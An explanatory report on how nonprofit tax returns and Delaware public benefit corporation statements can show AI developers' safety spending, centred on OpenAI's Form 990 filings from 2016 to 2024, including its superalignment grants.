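# What nonprofit and public benefit corporation filings reveal about AI developers' safety spending

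## The filings that nonprofits and public benefit corporations must make

Some developers of the most capable AI systems have unusual legal forms. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit that directors must balance against stockholders' financial interests. US law gives both nonprofits and PBCs reporting duties that ordinary private companies don't have. A nonprofit must make its yearly tax return public, and a PBC must report to its stockholders on what it has done to promote its stated benefit.

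AI developers often say that they spend heavily on safety, but no document they are required to produce has a line for that spending. A nonprofit's tax return comes closest, because it breaks spending down by program and by type of cost. A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) owes its stockholders a statement, but the statement can be complete without any dollar amounts. How much either document can show about safety spending depends on its detailed rules and on which costs count as safety.

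### What would count as a figure

Safety spending here means the money, staff time and computing power that a developer devotes to making AI systems safe. No filing rule defines the term, so each developer can decide what to include. Checking before release whether a model would help someone build a weapon is clearly safety work. Training a model to follow instructions is harder to classify because it makes the model less likely to do harm and also easier to sell, so somebody has to decide how much of its cost to count. A developer that owns its chips must also decide what price to assign to an hour of their use.

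A number is a verifiable figure if its category is defined, its entity and period are stated, the public can see it, and someone outside the organisation has checked it. Suppose a fictional charity, Larkfield AI Inc., posts a one-page schedule on its website showing that it alone spent $6.0 million on safety research in calendar year 2025. This includes $3.5 million in pay for two named research teams, $2.1 million for computing time billed to those teams, and $0.4 million in grants to universities. Larkfield counts staff who split their time in proportion to their timesheets. An independent accounting firm has compared the total with payroll, invoices and grant agreements, and its signed report, on the same page, confirms that the total follows the stated definition.

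Critics could still dispute Larkfield's $6.0 million, since one of the teams might spend half its week on product quality, but they know what the figure covers. The word "alone" makes clear that it excludes any sister company's costs, and without the accountant, readers would have only Larkfield's word for it.

### Who files what

OpenAI is two organisations for filing purposes. Its nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was founded in 2015 and is now called the OpenAI Foundation. It is a 501(c)(3) charity and has filed Form 990, the annual information return for tax-exempt organisations, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, part of the news organisation's database of nonprofit returns, covers 2016 to 2024. The 2024 return lists the nonprofit's expenses as less than $8 million, too little to run a laboratory of OpenAI's size.

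Since a restructuring in October 2025, the company that bears the costs of OpenAI's laboratory has been OpenAI Group PBC, which does not file Form 990. When OpenAI announced its plan for a PBC in May 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that it would be unique among AI PBCs because the nonprofit's board would still control it.

Anthropic is a PBC, not a nonprofit, so it doesn't file a public annual return with the IRS. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, looked for Anthropic's equivalent of the mission statements in OpenAI's returns and found incorporation certificates that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware. The 2021 certificate commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; later versions, up to 2024, use "the long term benefit of humanity" instead. Such a certificate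 sets the purpose against which a PBC reports but doesn't disclose its spending.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was once in the same group. It began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a structure that Peterson, in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*, compared with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nevada's rules looked stricter than Delaware's: according to The Decoder, xAI had to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and had to publish a report on its public impact. It did not keep the status long. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* dates the end to May 2024, on the strength of records at Nevada's secretary of state. The change attracted so little notice that Fortune still counted xAI among the PBCs a year later.

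Google and Meta build their models inside ordinary publicly traded companies, which report to investors through the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share markets. Any company about to sell shares to the public must also file a prospectus there, whatever its legal form. These requirements exist to inform investors and are unrelated to any public benefit.

| Developer | Legal form | Report that comes with the form | Who can see it |
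|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI nonprofit (OpenAI Foundation) | Tax-exempt charity | Yearly return to the IRS | Anyone |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Delaware PBC | Benefit statement, at least every two years | Stockholders; publication is optional |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | Benefit statement, at least every two years | Stockholders; publication is optional |
| xAI | Nevada benefit corporation from 2023 to May 2024 | Yearly report while the status lasted | Anyone |
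| Google, Meta | Ordinary corporations | None on public benefit | Not applicable |

### Form 990, part by part

Form 990 has twelve parts and a set of lettered schedules. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) require most tax-exempt organisations to complete the form if they have gross receipts of at least $200,000 or assets of at least $500,000.

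With a few exceptions, an organisation may not file a consolidated return that includes another organisation with its own taxpayer number. If a charity partly owns a company that is taxed as a partnership, it adds its share of the company's revenue and expenses to its own. If the company is taxed as a corporation, its expenses stay off the charity's return. A laboratory could therefore take its payroll out of public view by switching from partnership to corporate tax status, without changing its research.

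In Part III of Form 990, the filer states its mission, as adopted by its board, and describes the three programs on which it spent the most. For each program, a charity must report total expenses, the grants included in that total and any revenue the program earned. It must also describe results with specific measurements, such as clients served or publications issued. Where the output is intangible, as in research, it must describe the objective. Smaller programs are described on Schedule O, a continuation sheet, and Part III gives only their combined cost.

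Under current law, a nonprofit laboratory could report a dollar figure for safety research in its federal return by treating it as a separate program, but nothing requires it to. The IRS defines a program service as an activity that accomplishes the organisation's exempt purpose, and in practice the filer decides where one activity ends and the next begins. If the laboratory describes all its work as a single program called AI research, readers cannot separate safety spending from the total.

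The expense figures also leave out donated services and the free use of equipment, an omission that matters more for an AI laboratory than for a soup kitchen. A filer may mention these gifts when it describes a program, but it must exclude their value from its expenses, even where ordinary accounting rules would include it. If a cloud company lets a nonprofit run safety experiments on its servers for free, the expenses in Part III won't include the value of that server use.

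**Part IX** is a table of the organisation's expenses. Its rows list types of expense, such as grants, officers' pay, other salaries, legal fees, information technology, rent, travel and depreciation, with space to name the four largest expenses that fit nowhere else. Its columns divide each expense between program services, management and fundraising. The program services column totals the spending that the organisation assigns to its charitable purpose, called program service expenses.

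The IRS illustrates the split with an employee who spends 40 percent of their time on fundraising and 60 percent on managing programs. The filer must divide the salary between the two columns in the same proportions, and may not put all of it under programs just because most of it belongs there. An organisation whose accounting system does not allocate costs may use "any reasonable method". It must document the method in its own records but need not include those records in the public return.

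The same arithmetic would work for safety. A researcher who spends two days a week testing models for dangerous abilities could count as 40 percent safety spending. But the columns don't separate safety from other work. If a charity's purpose is to develop AI for the good of humanity, the engineer who makes a model more capable and the colleague who looks for its dangers both belong in the program column. Program service expenses of $50 million at such a charity are what it spent on its mission, as it understands that mission, and are easily mistaken for safety spending.

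In **Part XII**, the filer answers yes or no to whether an independent accountant compiled, reviewed or audited its financial statements for the year, and whether a committee oversees that work. In a compilation, the accountant arranges management's numbers into statements and gives no assurance that they are right. In a review, the accountant questions management and looks for figures that seem out of line. In an audit, the accountant tests the records and gives a formal opinion on whether the statements are fair under the accounting rules.

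The accountant's work covers the financial statements, which are separate from the return. Hospitals must attach their statements to the return. Other filers with audited statements only reconcile the totals on Schedule D, so the public can learn from Form 990 that an audit took place but cannot read the audit there. The accountant's work reported in Part XII also does not cover the program descriptions in Part III. An auditor who has confirmed that a laboratory paid $20 million in salaries has little reason to ask whether the people who received the money were working on safety.

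**Schedule I**, the list of grants to US organisations, is the part of the return that an outsider could check most easily. For each organisation that received more than $5,000 in the year, the filer gives the name, address, taxpayer number, and the amount and purpose of the grant. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024) forbid general terms such as "charitable" or "scientific" for the purpose, but they include "general support" among their examples of acceptable descriptions, along with nursing services and laboratory construction.

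A reader could add up the grants listed on Schedule I that went to groups working on AI safety. The return identifies the organization and the period, it is public, and the reader could ask each recipient whether the money arrived. But the reader would have to decide which grants count as safety spending, and a general support grant to a university might or might not. The total would also miss grants to foreign groups, which go on a different schedule. The larger gap is that Schedule I leaves out the pay of the charity's own employees and of contractors who serve its direct needs, which is nearly all the safety spending of a laboratory that does its research in house.

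**Schedule R** covers related organisations, and it is the only place on the return where a company that does the charity's work might be named. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule R (Form 990)* (2024), a charity controls a stock corporation if it owns more than half of the stock, by votes or by value. A charity with a minority of the shares by value therefore controls the company only if those shares carry more than half of the votes. A charity controls a nonprofit subsidiary if it has the power to choose most of the board.

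On Schedule R, a charity with a related company that pays tax as a corporation reports the company's name, main activity and legal home, the percentage of the stock that the charity holds, and the charity's share of the company's total income and year-end assets. The charity calculates its share by multiplying each total by the fraction of the company's stock value that it holds. A charity with 60 percent of a company that had $10 billion of income and $20 billion of assets would report $6 billion and $12 billion. It would not report what the company spent on safety or anything else. The charity must also list grants, loans, payments for services and other dealings with a company it controls when any one type exceeds $50,000 in the year.

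An officer of the organisation signs the return in Part II, under penalties of perjury. In the standard wording, which appears on a return posted by ICANN (2026), the body that coordinates internet domain names, the signer declares that the return is "true, correct, and complete" to the best of their knowledge and belief. A paid preparer generally has to sign as well. Wilful fraud can bring fines and prison. The IRS can charge a larger organisation $130 a day, up to $65,000, for a late, incomplete or incorrect return. An organisation that files nothing for three years in a row automatically loses its tax exemption.

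The threat of prison discourages officers from inventing numbers, but it does much less to discourage vague ones. An officer who signs a return with the entry "AI research, $50 million" has sworn to nothing about safety. The officer is also an insider, so the signature is not an outside check.

The public has very good access to Form 990 returns. An organisation must keep each return, including schedules and attachments, open to inspection for three years, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*, although a charity other than a private foundation may withhold its donors' names and addresses. The organisation should usually provide a copy immediately to anyone who asks in person and within 30 days to anyone who asks in writing, unless it has already put the return online. The IRS must also make these returns available. Returns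 can be slow to appear, because the return for a calendar year is not due until 15 May of the next year and filers can get an automatic extension.

Private foundations file a different return, Form 990-PF. A public charity must switch to it if it no longer passes the tests for public charity status, which depend largely on where its support comes from. The word "foundation" in an organisation's name does not determine which return it files.

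### Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter has eight short sections, of which sections 365 to 367 determine what information anyone can get from a PBC and how they can act on that information.

Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit stated in its certificate. The section assigns no weights to these interests, and it gives directors a great deal of protection. They satisfy their duty if a decision is informed, disinterested and not such that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. A board would probably be within its rights to halve its safety budget after a proper discussion, or to double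 it at the stockholders' expense.

Reporting comes in section 366. At least every two years a PBC must give its stockholders a benefit statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include:

- the objectives that the board has set for promoting them;
- the standards that the board has adopted to measure progress;
- objective factual information, based on those standards, about the company's success in meeting the objectives;
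- an assessment of that success.

The objective facts that a PBC must include in its statement have to follow from standards that its own board picks. If a board adopted "the share of research computing that goes to safety work" as a standard, the statement would have to give that share, and stockholders would have something close to a safety spending figure, at least for computing. If another board adopted "a published safety evaluation for every major model", its company could also comply by listing evaluations, without mentioning money.

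The statement also goes only to stockholders. Section 366 does not require the company to publish it, file it with the state or have an outsider check it. A PBC's certificate of incorporation or bylaws can require more, and the section lists the options: issuing the statement more often than every two years, making it available to the public, and using a third party's standard or obtaining periodic certification from a third party. The last two would provide public access and some outside scrutiny. But certification that a company promotes its public benefit would not verify how much it spends on safety, and the company would still need to define safety spending and report a figure. Anthropic has published a report on its public benefit, although section 366 alone did not require it to.

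Under section 367, stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares. If the shares are listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In a private PBC worth $100 billion, the plaintiffs would need $2 billion of stock. If the company listed at the same value, they would need $2 million, which might be a small part of a pension fund's holdings.

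Section 367 covers only suits over the balancing duty in section 365, not suits over disclosure. The subchapter sets no fine for a benefit statement that is late or contains little information. Someone who doubts a PBC's announcements about its safety work but owns no stock in it cannot sue over the balancing duty and has no right under section 366 to see the statement.

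## OpenAI's tax returns for 2016 to 2018, when the nonprofit was the whole laboratory

From 2016 to 2018, OpenAI was a nonprofit that employed its own researchers, rented the offices and bought the computing time, so its Form 990s included the laboratory's costs. These returns are more likely than OpenAI's later ones to give a figure for safety spending.

OpenAI's returns for these years cover the laboratory almost completely. The small exceptions are payments that related organisations made to staff, which appear in the pay lists that ProPublica reproduces. These organisations paid Chris Clark, the chief operating officer, $164,871 in 2016 and $150,000 in 2017, and David Lansky, the general counsel, $52,019 in 2017. OpenAI reported no such payments for 2018. It did report owning a "disregarded entity", a company that tax law treats as part of its owner, but that company's costs belong on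 OpenAI's return.

### Salaries and computing

OpenAI spent $11.2 million in 2016, $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018. Staff and cloud computing took more than four-fifths of the money each year.

| Millions of dollars, rounded | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, benefits and payroll taxes | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.4 |
| Cloud computing | 2.3 | 7.9 | 30.6 |
| Everything else | 1.9 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
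| Total expenses | 11.2 | 28.7 | 51.5 |

Total spending rose by $22.9 million between 2017 and 2018, nearly all of it because of computing, while spending on staff fell slightly. The 2018 return lists cloud computing as a single entry of $30,574,302, according to *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a page on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofit filings. The next largest cost after computing and staff was rent, at $2.3 million.

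OpenAI's founders had decided by then that they needed far more computing power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, explained why in 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. In 2017 OpenAI's software had beaten a top player of the video game Dota 2, and the victory started a discussion about raising money through a for-profit company. Sutskever told jurors the victory showed that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer", according to the radio station AM 870 The Answer.

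OpenAI also changed how it divided its costs between programs and management in Part IX. For 2016 it put all pay under programs, even the chief operating officer's, and all rent under management, according to Siviq's reproduction of the return's data. For 2018 it split both, along with benefits, payroll taxes, travel, conferences and depreciation, and the program share of every one of these lines is 78.4 percent. Separate records of travel and desk use would be unlikely to produce the same percentage each time. OpenAI seems to have applied one organisation-wide percentage to most of the page, which the IRS allows if the method is reasonable. The return therefore doesn't show how individual researchers divided their time.

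### A single program

After that split, OpenAI's program service expenses for 2018 came to $45,962,818. In Part III, OpenAI assigned the full amount to one program, as it had done with $10,554,876 in 2016.

In describing its 2016 program, OpenAI listed "building a safety team" along with setting up a research team, releasing a test version of OpenAI Gym (a toolkit for training AI by trial and error), publishing papers, holding a conference and developing computing infrastructure. It didn't give an amount for any of these.

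The 2018 description doesn't mention a safety team. OpenAI reported that it had published its Charter, a statement of the principles behind its work, and started two training schemes, Fellows and Scholars. It also reported that it had trained a robot hand to manipulate objects and scaled up its algorithms until they beat a team of very strong Dota 2 players. Two of its leaders had testified to Congress about ethical norms and the need for government to measure AI progress. The robot and the game fit the plans for games, a household robot and language that OpenAI gave the IRS when it applied for tax exemption in 2016, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

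OpenAI still had safety staff in 2018, though these descriptions alone might suggest that it had lost its 2016 safety team by then. Joshua Achiam, a researcher who joined in 2017, testified at the Musk trial about a 2018 staff meeting at which Musk explained why he was leaving the board. Several of the safety staff asked what would happen if Musk started a race to build human-level AI, Local News Matters reported. The program description lists achievements that OpenAI chose to mention, so an omission is weak evidence about the budget.

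### An attempt at a safety figure for 2018

Based on Part III alone, OpenAI's program spending on safety in 2018 could have been anywhere from zero to $46.0 million. The obvious way to narrow that range is to look for the people who did the safety work.

The return lists the organisation's directors, its officers and its five best-paid other employees. Nine of the people on the list drew pay, and six of those had research or technical jobs:

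| Name | Title on the 2018 return | Pay, before benefits |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | Senior Researcher | $541,667 |
| Jakub Pachocki | Research Lead | $416,667 |
| Szymon Sidor | Technical Staff | $413,334 |
| Diederik Kingma | Technical Staff | $385,128 |
| Dario Amodei | Research Director | $384,167 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Research Director | $175,000 |

None of these titles mentions safety. The return also gives no basis for deciding how much of Amodei's salary to count as safety spending, because a research director at a laboratory with one undivided program directs research of every kind. A reader who knows him as a later co-founder of Anthropic might count all of his pay, which would come to $384,167, less than 1 percent of the program's spending.

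Schulman is also hard to classify. He specialised in reinforcement learning, which means training a system by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI used it for capability work, to win at Dota 2, and some years later for what was arguably safety work, to make chatbots act more as people wanted.

Even if all six worked only on safety, their combined pay of $2.3 million would account for about 15 percent of what OpenAI spent on staff. Most of the rest went to people not named in the return, and the return doesn't reliably show how many of them were senior. OpenAI reported that nine individuals received more than $100,000 in 2018, exactly the number of paid people it listed. That count is probably a mistake. About $10 million in salaries remained for the other 104 employees, or roughly $98,000 each, so nearly all of them would have had to earn just under $100,000. OpenAI had also reported 16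 such individuals for 2016, when it had fewer than half as many employees.

An outsider could also try to estimate safety spending from headcount instead of names. If a former employee remembered how many people worked on safety in 2018, the outsider could apply the safety team's share of the staff to the $12.1 million of pay, benefits and payroll taxes that OpenAI assigned to its program.

The first difficulty is that the size of the staff is uncertain. OpenAI reported 113 employees, but that figure includes everyone on the payroll at any point in the year, including summer interns and people who left. Achiam remembered about 50 or 60 people at the meeting with Musk, almost the entire staff at the time. Ten people would be 9 percent of the reported total, or 18 percent of 55, the midpoint of Achiam's estimate.

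Safety's share of computing costs is even harder to estimate, because the return reports all computing on one line. Computing made up two-thirds of program spending, and the safety team might have used it in proportion to its size or hardly at all.

| Assumption about the ten people | Staff cost | Computing | Safety figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 113 employees, no computing | $1.1 million | $0 | $1.1 million |
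| 10 of 113 employees, proportional computing | $1.1 million | $2.7 million | $3.8 million |
| 10 of 55 employees, proportional computing | $2.2 million | $5.6 million | $7.8 million |

The highest of these estimates is seven times the lowest, though all three start from the same ten people and the same return. The proportional shares of computing are probably too high, because the main technical achievement OpenAI promoted that year was scaling up its algorithms to play Dota 2, which takes a great deal of computing. This is a guess about how a laboratory works. Usage records for each project could provide an actual figure, but Form 990 doesn't require them. The figure of ten people is also an assumption, and a real count would require deciding how to classify researchers like Schulman.

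A grant from a donor that cared about safety also does not show how much OpenAI spent on it. In March 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million, to be paid at $10 million a year. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to oversee safety and governance work with another director. But the grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything within its mission. The funder noted in *OpenAI — General Support* (Good Ventures, 2017) that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on "advancing the state of the art". The 2018 return lists Karnofsky as an unpaid director, so his role adds nothing to a total based on salaries.

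The Musk trial produced a more detailed accounting of some of the same money. OpenAI said that Musk had donated $38 million, which it had spent "in service of the mission", according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant who testified for OpenAI, traced the donations and told the court that they had all gone towards the nonprofit's mission. The money had paid for "functional expenses" such as salaries and computing, according to AIChief's *Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant, delivered the granular, yet crucial, testimony on*, a summary of reporting by The Verge. Part IX of the tax returns uses the same categories. Musk's side disputed how Dudney had treated accounts that mixed money from different sources.

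KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI. Neither outcome would have shown how much OpenAI spent on safety. Spending on Dota 2 and spending on the safety team both counted fully towards OpenAI's mission, so even tracing every donation perfectly would not separate the two.

### The laboratory's size and pay

The returns are much better evidence of the laboratory's size. OpenAI's total expenses for 2018 are nearly verifiable, because the category is simple, the entity and year are clear, anyone can read the return, and an outside accountant audited the financial statements.

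On its 2018 return, OpenAI answered yes to the question whether an independent accountant had audited its financial statements, and it reconciled the return with them. Siviq's summary of the return has "No" beside audited financial statements, but OpenAI's answer appears in the return's own data, lower on the same page. Total expenses are $51,549,009 in both the return and the statements. Total revenue differs by $20 million because a donor pledged that sum in 2017 and paid it in 2018. OpenAI explained in *Schedule O* that it counted the money in 2017 in its accounts and in 2018 on its tax return.

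The 2016 total is weaker evidence, since OpenAI reported that nobody had audited, reviewed or compiled that year's financial statements. The 2018 audit also has limits, because OpenAI reported that no committee was responsible for overseeing it, and the return doesn't include the audited statements. OpenAI did write on Schedule O that other documents were "available upon request".

These totals limit how much OpenAI could have spent on safety in its early years. It spent $15.4 million on its entire staff in 2018, so it could not have spent $20 million on safety researchers that year, however broadly safety is defined. The return doesn't show whether it spent a smaller amount, such as $3 million.

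Public attention focused on pay. *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018) cited a "little-noticed tax filing" showing that OpenAI had paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016 and another researcher, Ian Goodfellow, more than $800,000. Salaries like these were widely known in Silicon Valley, but companies did not have to publish them. The later returns show that Sutskever's pay fell to $748,908 in 2017 and $175,000 in 2018.

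The 2018 return also shows that OpenAI spent twice as much on cloud computing as on staff. No later OpenAI return gives the cost of the whole laboratory or the split between staff and computing, because the work moved to a company in 2019 and the nonprofit's reported expenses fell to $3.3 million.

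## OpenAI's tax returns for 2019 to 2024, after the work moved to a company

In 2019 OpenAI moved its laboratory from the nonprofit to a new company, OpenAI LP, a partnership that could take money from investors. The nonprofit controlled the partnership and kept filing Form 990 every year, but its expenses fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. The expenses that ProPublica lists for 2019 to 2024 total $29.6 million, less than the nonprofit spent on cloud computing in 2018 alone.

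Most of what was left went to grants. The grant totals below come from the returns. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 gives the totals for both 2021 and 2022.

| Year | Total expenses | Grants | Grants as a share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3,332,917 | $150,000 | 5% |
| 2020 | $12,990,543 | $10,250,005 | 79% |
| 2021 | $1,389,564 | $75,000 | 5% |
| 2022 | $1,294,149 | $363,333 | 28% |
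| 2023 | $2,866,846 | $2,641,712 | 92% |
| 2024 | $7,775,308 | $7,610,333 | 98% |

The jump in 2020 came from grants to other organisations, not from the laboratory. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year lists a grant of $10 million to UBI Charitable, which supports universal basic income. Most of the other recipients were civil rights groups, such as the ACLU Foundation, and none was an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave the purpose of every grant as "Support".

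### How the laboratory left the return

OpenAI LP was a partnership for tax purposes, and a charity reports its share of a partnership's expenses, so the nonprofit's returns might still have shown some of the laboratory's costs. If the nonprofit had held a 2 percent share of a laboratory that cost $1 billion a year, its return would have included $20 million of those costs.

In notes to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 and to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the nonprofit stated that it had been allocated none of the company's income or loss for the year. The company was a "capped-profit" business, in which investors and employees can receive profits only up to a limit. The nonprofit held a small investment interest, in exchange for the assets it had put in at the start, and a right to any profits above the caps. That right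 could become very valuable, but in the meantime it put none of the company's costs on the nonprofit's return.

The nonprofit's control of the partnership was separate from rights to its profit. The nonprofit wholly owned a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the partnership as its general partner. Tax law treats OpenAI GP LLC as part of the nonprofit, so any costs of that company belonged on the nonprofit's return, but the partnership's costs did not.

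On its 2024 return, OpenAI answered "No" to a question about whether it had a "controlled entity" under one section of the tax code. A few pages earlier, it had described what it achieved "through its control of the OpenAI for-profit entities". Both statements can be true, because that section defines control of a partnership as owning more than half of its profits or capital, and the nonprofit's control came from its power to manage.

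OpenAI presented the separation as a way to protect its tax exemption. In its 2021 return, it said that it kept control of the general partner, that the partnership agreement put charitable purposes ahead of maximising profits, and that its contracts with the partnership had to be on arm's-length terms or better for the nonprofit. By 2023 OpenAI had added another safeguard, a structure in which the activities of the for-profit companies "would not flow through to the Organization". A charity has good reasons to keep a large business separate from its tax status, but the separation also took the payroll and computing bills out of public view.

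The laboratory now appeared on the return only as names in a list of related companies. Schedule R for 2020 listed two, OpenAI LP and a corporation called OpenAI LLC. For 2024 OpenAI listed twelve, three partnerships and nine corporations, and described the main activity of each as "Research and Technology". It left the columns for its share of their income, its share of their assets and its percentage of ownership blank for all twelve. A blank may mean zero. The return gives a street address in Dublin for OpenAI Ireland Limited, but it doesn't show what that company or any of the others earned, owned or spent.

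### Shared staff and a negative salary bill

The nonprofit kept some employees and offices and charged the partnership for sharing them. For 2020 the nonprofit reported $3,195,448 for shared facilities and $691,685 for shared employees, and the partnership reimbursed the total of $3,887,133.

These reimbursements probably explain why ProPublica's 2019 data list the nonprofit's "other salaries and wages" as minus $1,264,221, which looks like a typing error. The same data show that the nonprofit did pay five technical and engineering employees a total of $891,907 that year. One of them, the reinforcement learning researcher John Schulman, received $216,667 from the nonprofit and $250,265 from related organisations as he moved from one payroll to the other.

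OpenAI seems to have subtracted the partnership's reimbursements from its own salary line instead of counting them as revenue. To get from $891,907 to minus $1,264,221, it would have had to subtract about $2.2 million, and more if other employees were on the payroll. This is an inference, but the later returns fit it well:

- In 2020 the nonprofit's total revenue was $3.5 million, less than the reimbursement from the partnership, so OpenAI can't have counted all of that money as revenue.
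- In 2021, according to OpenAI's *Schedule R (Form 990)*, it shared facilities worth $3,593,788 with the partnership, more than twice its total expenses for the year.
- In 2023 OpenAI reported no salary expense at all, yet its pay list has $53,720 from the nonprofit to two people. One was Emmett Shear, who received $3,720 for ten days as chief executive in November.

So even the small totals in the table above are probably net of the company's reimbursements. Safety researchers' salaries after 2018 are hard to trace through the nonprofit's accounts because most researchers had left its payroll, and reimbursements may have offset the pay of those who remained.

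By 2024 the nonprofit had one employee. Chris Clark, its treasurer and secretary, received $12,933 from it and $166,484 from related organisations. OpenAI explained that the nonprofit's share was based on "a conservative estimate" of the time he gave it. The return lists 10 hours a week for the nonprofit and 30 for the related organisations, so the nonprofit accounted for a quarter of his hours but about 7 percent of his pay. Any safety spending figure that depends on dividing people's time would require similar choices for hundreds of employees, and could change greatly depending on the method.

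### The grants of 2024

The 2024 return has a single program, which cost $7,672,066. Grants made up $7,610,333 of that. The remaining $61,733 consisted of $45,000 of depreciation, Clark's $12,933 and $3,800 of office expenses, so none of it went on research inside OpenAI. The useful part of the return is Schedule I, where the recipients are:

| Recipient | Stated purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | Superalignment research grant | $950,000 |
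| University of California, Berkeley | Superalignment research grant | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | Superalignment research grant | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | Superalignment research grant | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | Superalignment research grant | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two grants) | Superalignment research grant | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI | Superalignment research grant | $250,000 |
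| Toyota Technological Institute | Superalignment research grant | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | Superalignment research grant | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | Superalignment research grant | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | Superalignment research grant | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | Superalignment research grant | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | Superalignment research grant | $133,000 |
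| Meridian Prime | AI Safety Fund | $1,000,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Research to ensure AI safety | $333,333 |
| Operation Hope | Research on AI and economic opportunity | $500,000 |
| Turnio PBC | Language models for education, health and economics | $500,000 |
| Benefits Data Trust | OpenAI Economic Opportunity Prize | $100,000 |
| Digital Green Foundation | AI for small-scale farming | $100,000 |
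| Khan Academy | AI tutor for school districts | $100,000 |
| Recidiviz | OpenAI Foundation Day grant | $50,000 |

"Superalignment" was OpenAI's name for the problem of keeping AI systems much more capable than people under human control. A narrow count of safety grants for 2024 includes only the fourteen with that label, which total $4,927,000. A broad count adds the Center for AI Safety and the AI Safety Fund, for a total of $6,260,333, or 82 percent of the year's grants. A total below $4.9 million would seem to require disputing that alignment research is safety work.

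The 2023 grants are much harder to sort. Only one, $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, has a stated purpose that mentions safety. But OpenAI also gave Duke University $333,333 for research on "AI Morality" and funded several experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow. One of these grants went to the Institute for Meaning Alignment. A search for "alignment" would find it by the recipient's name, though its stated purpose was "Democratic Fine-tuning". Including the morality and public-input grants raises the 2023 safety total to $1,452,712.

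| Stated purpose of the grants | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety or alignment | $333,333 | $6,260,333 |
| AI morality and public input into AI's rules | $1,119,379 | $0 |
| AI research, without further detail | $394,000 | $0 |
| Education, economics, journalism and other purposes | $795,000 | $1,350,000 |
| All grants | $2,641,712 | $7,610,333 |

Counting only the first row gives a roughly nineteenfold rise in OpenAI's safety grants between 2023 and 2024, and including the second gives a roughly fourfold rise. Either count is valid. The return doesn't give enough information to classify the third row, because $288,000 of it went to foreign organisations that Schedule F, the schedule for activities abroad, lists by region and not by name. For example, an outsider can't identify the recipient of a $110,000 grant for "AI Research" in Europe and ask what it funded.

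The 2024 total is the closest thing in these six returns to a verifiable figure for safety spending, and the 22 grants add up exactly to the grant expenses in Part IX. But fourteen of the grants share one label, which doesn't show what each university studied. OpenAI also stated only that it "may require" a written agreement or periodic reports from a grantee, depending on the grant.

The nonprofit paid for these grants in 2024 mainly out of its savings, not with money from the company, and its net assets fell from $21.1 million to $14.0 million. It reported no gifts from related organisations that year and only $4,433 in contributions from all other sources. Much of its savings dated from 2019, when donors gave it $33.6 million just as it stopped paying the laboratory's costs.

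Press reports in September 2024 said the company expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion, which implies costs of around $8.7 billion. The nonprofit's safety grants, on the broad count, equal less than 0.1 percent of that. But the $8.7 billion also includes the cost of the company's own safety researchers, so this percentage understates OpenAI's safety effort. Those researchers could cost a hundred times as much as the grants or more, and the nonprofit's return provides no basis for an estimate.

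### The company's safety work, described without amounts

The dollar amounts in Part III cover only the nonprofit, but the text beside them also describes the company's work. In the 2020 return, OpenAI described its program as the release of GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, along with a music generator, an image model and a tool for inspecting neural networks. The cost listed beside this description is $10,864,866, nearly all of which was the grant for basic income and the smaller gifts to other charities. Someone who read only this part of the return could easily think that GPT-3 had cost the nonprofit $10.9 million.

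OpenAI made the later descriptions clearer by separating the nonprofit's grants from the for-profit companies' work. The list of the companies' work is long and includes a good deal of safety work. For 2023, OpenAI mentioned its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and its tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it gave no cost for either.

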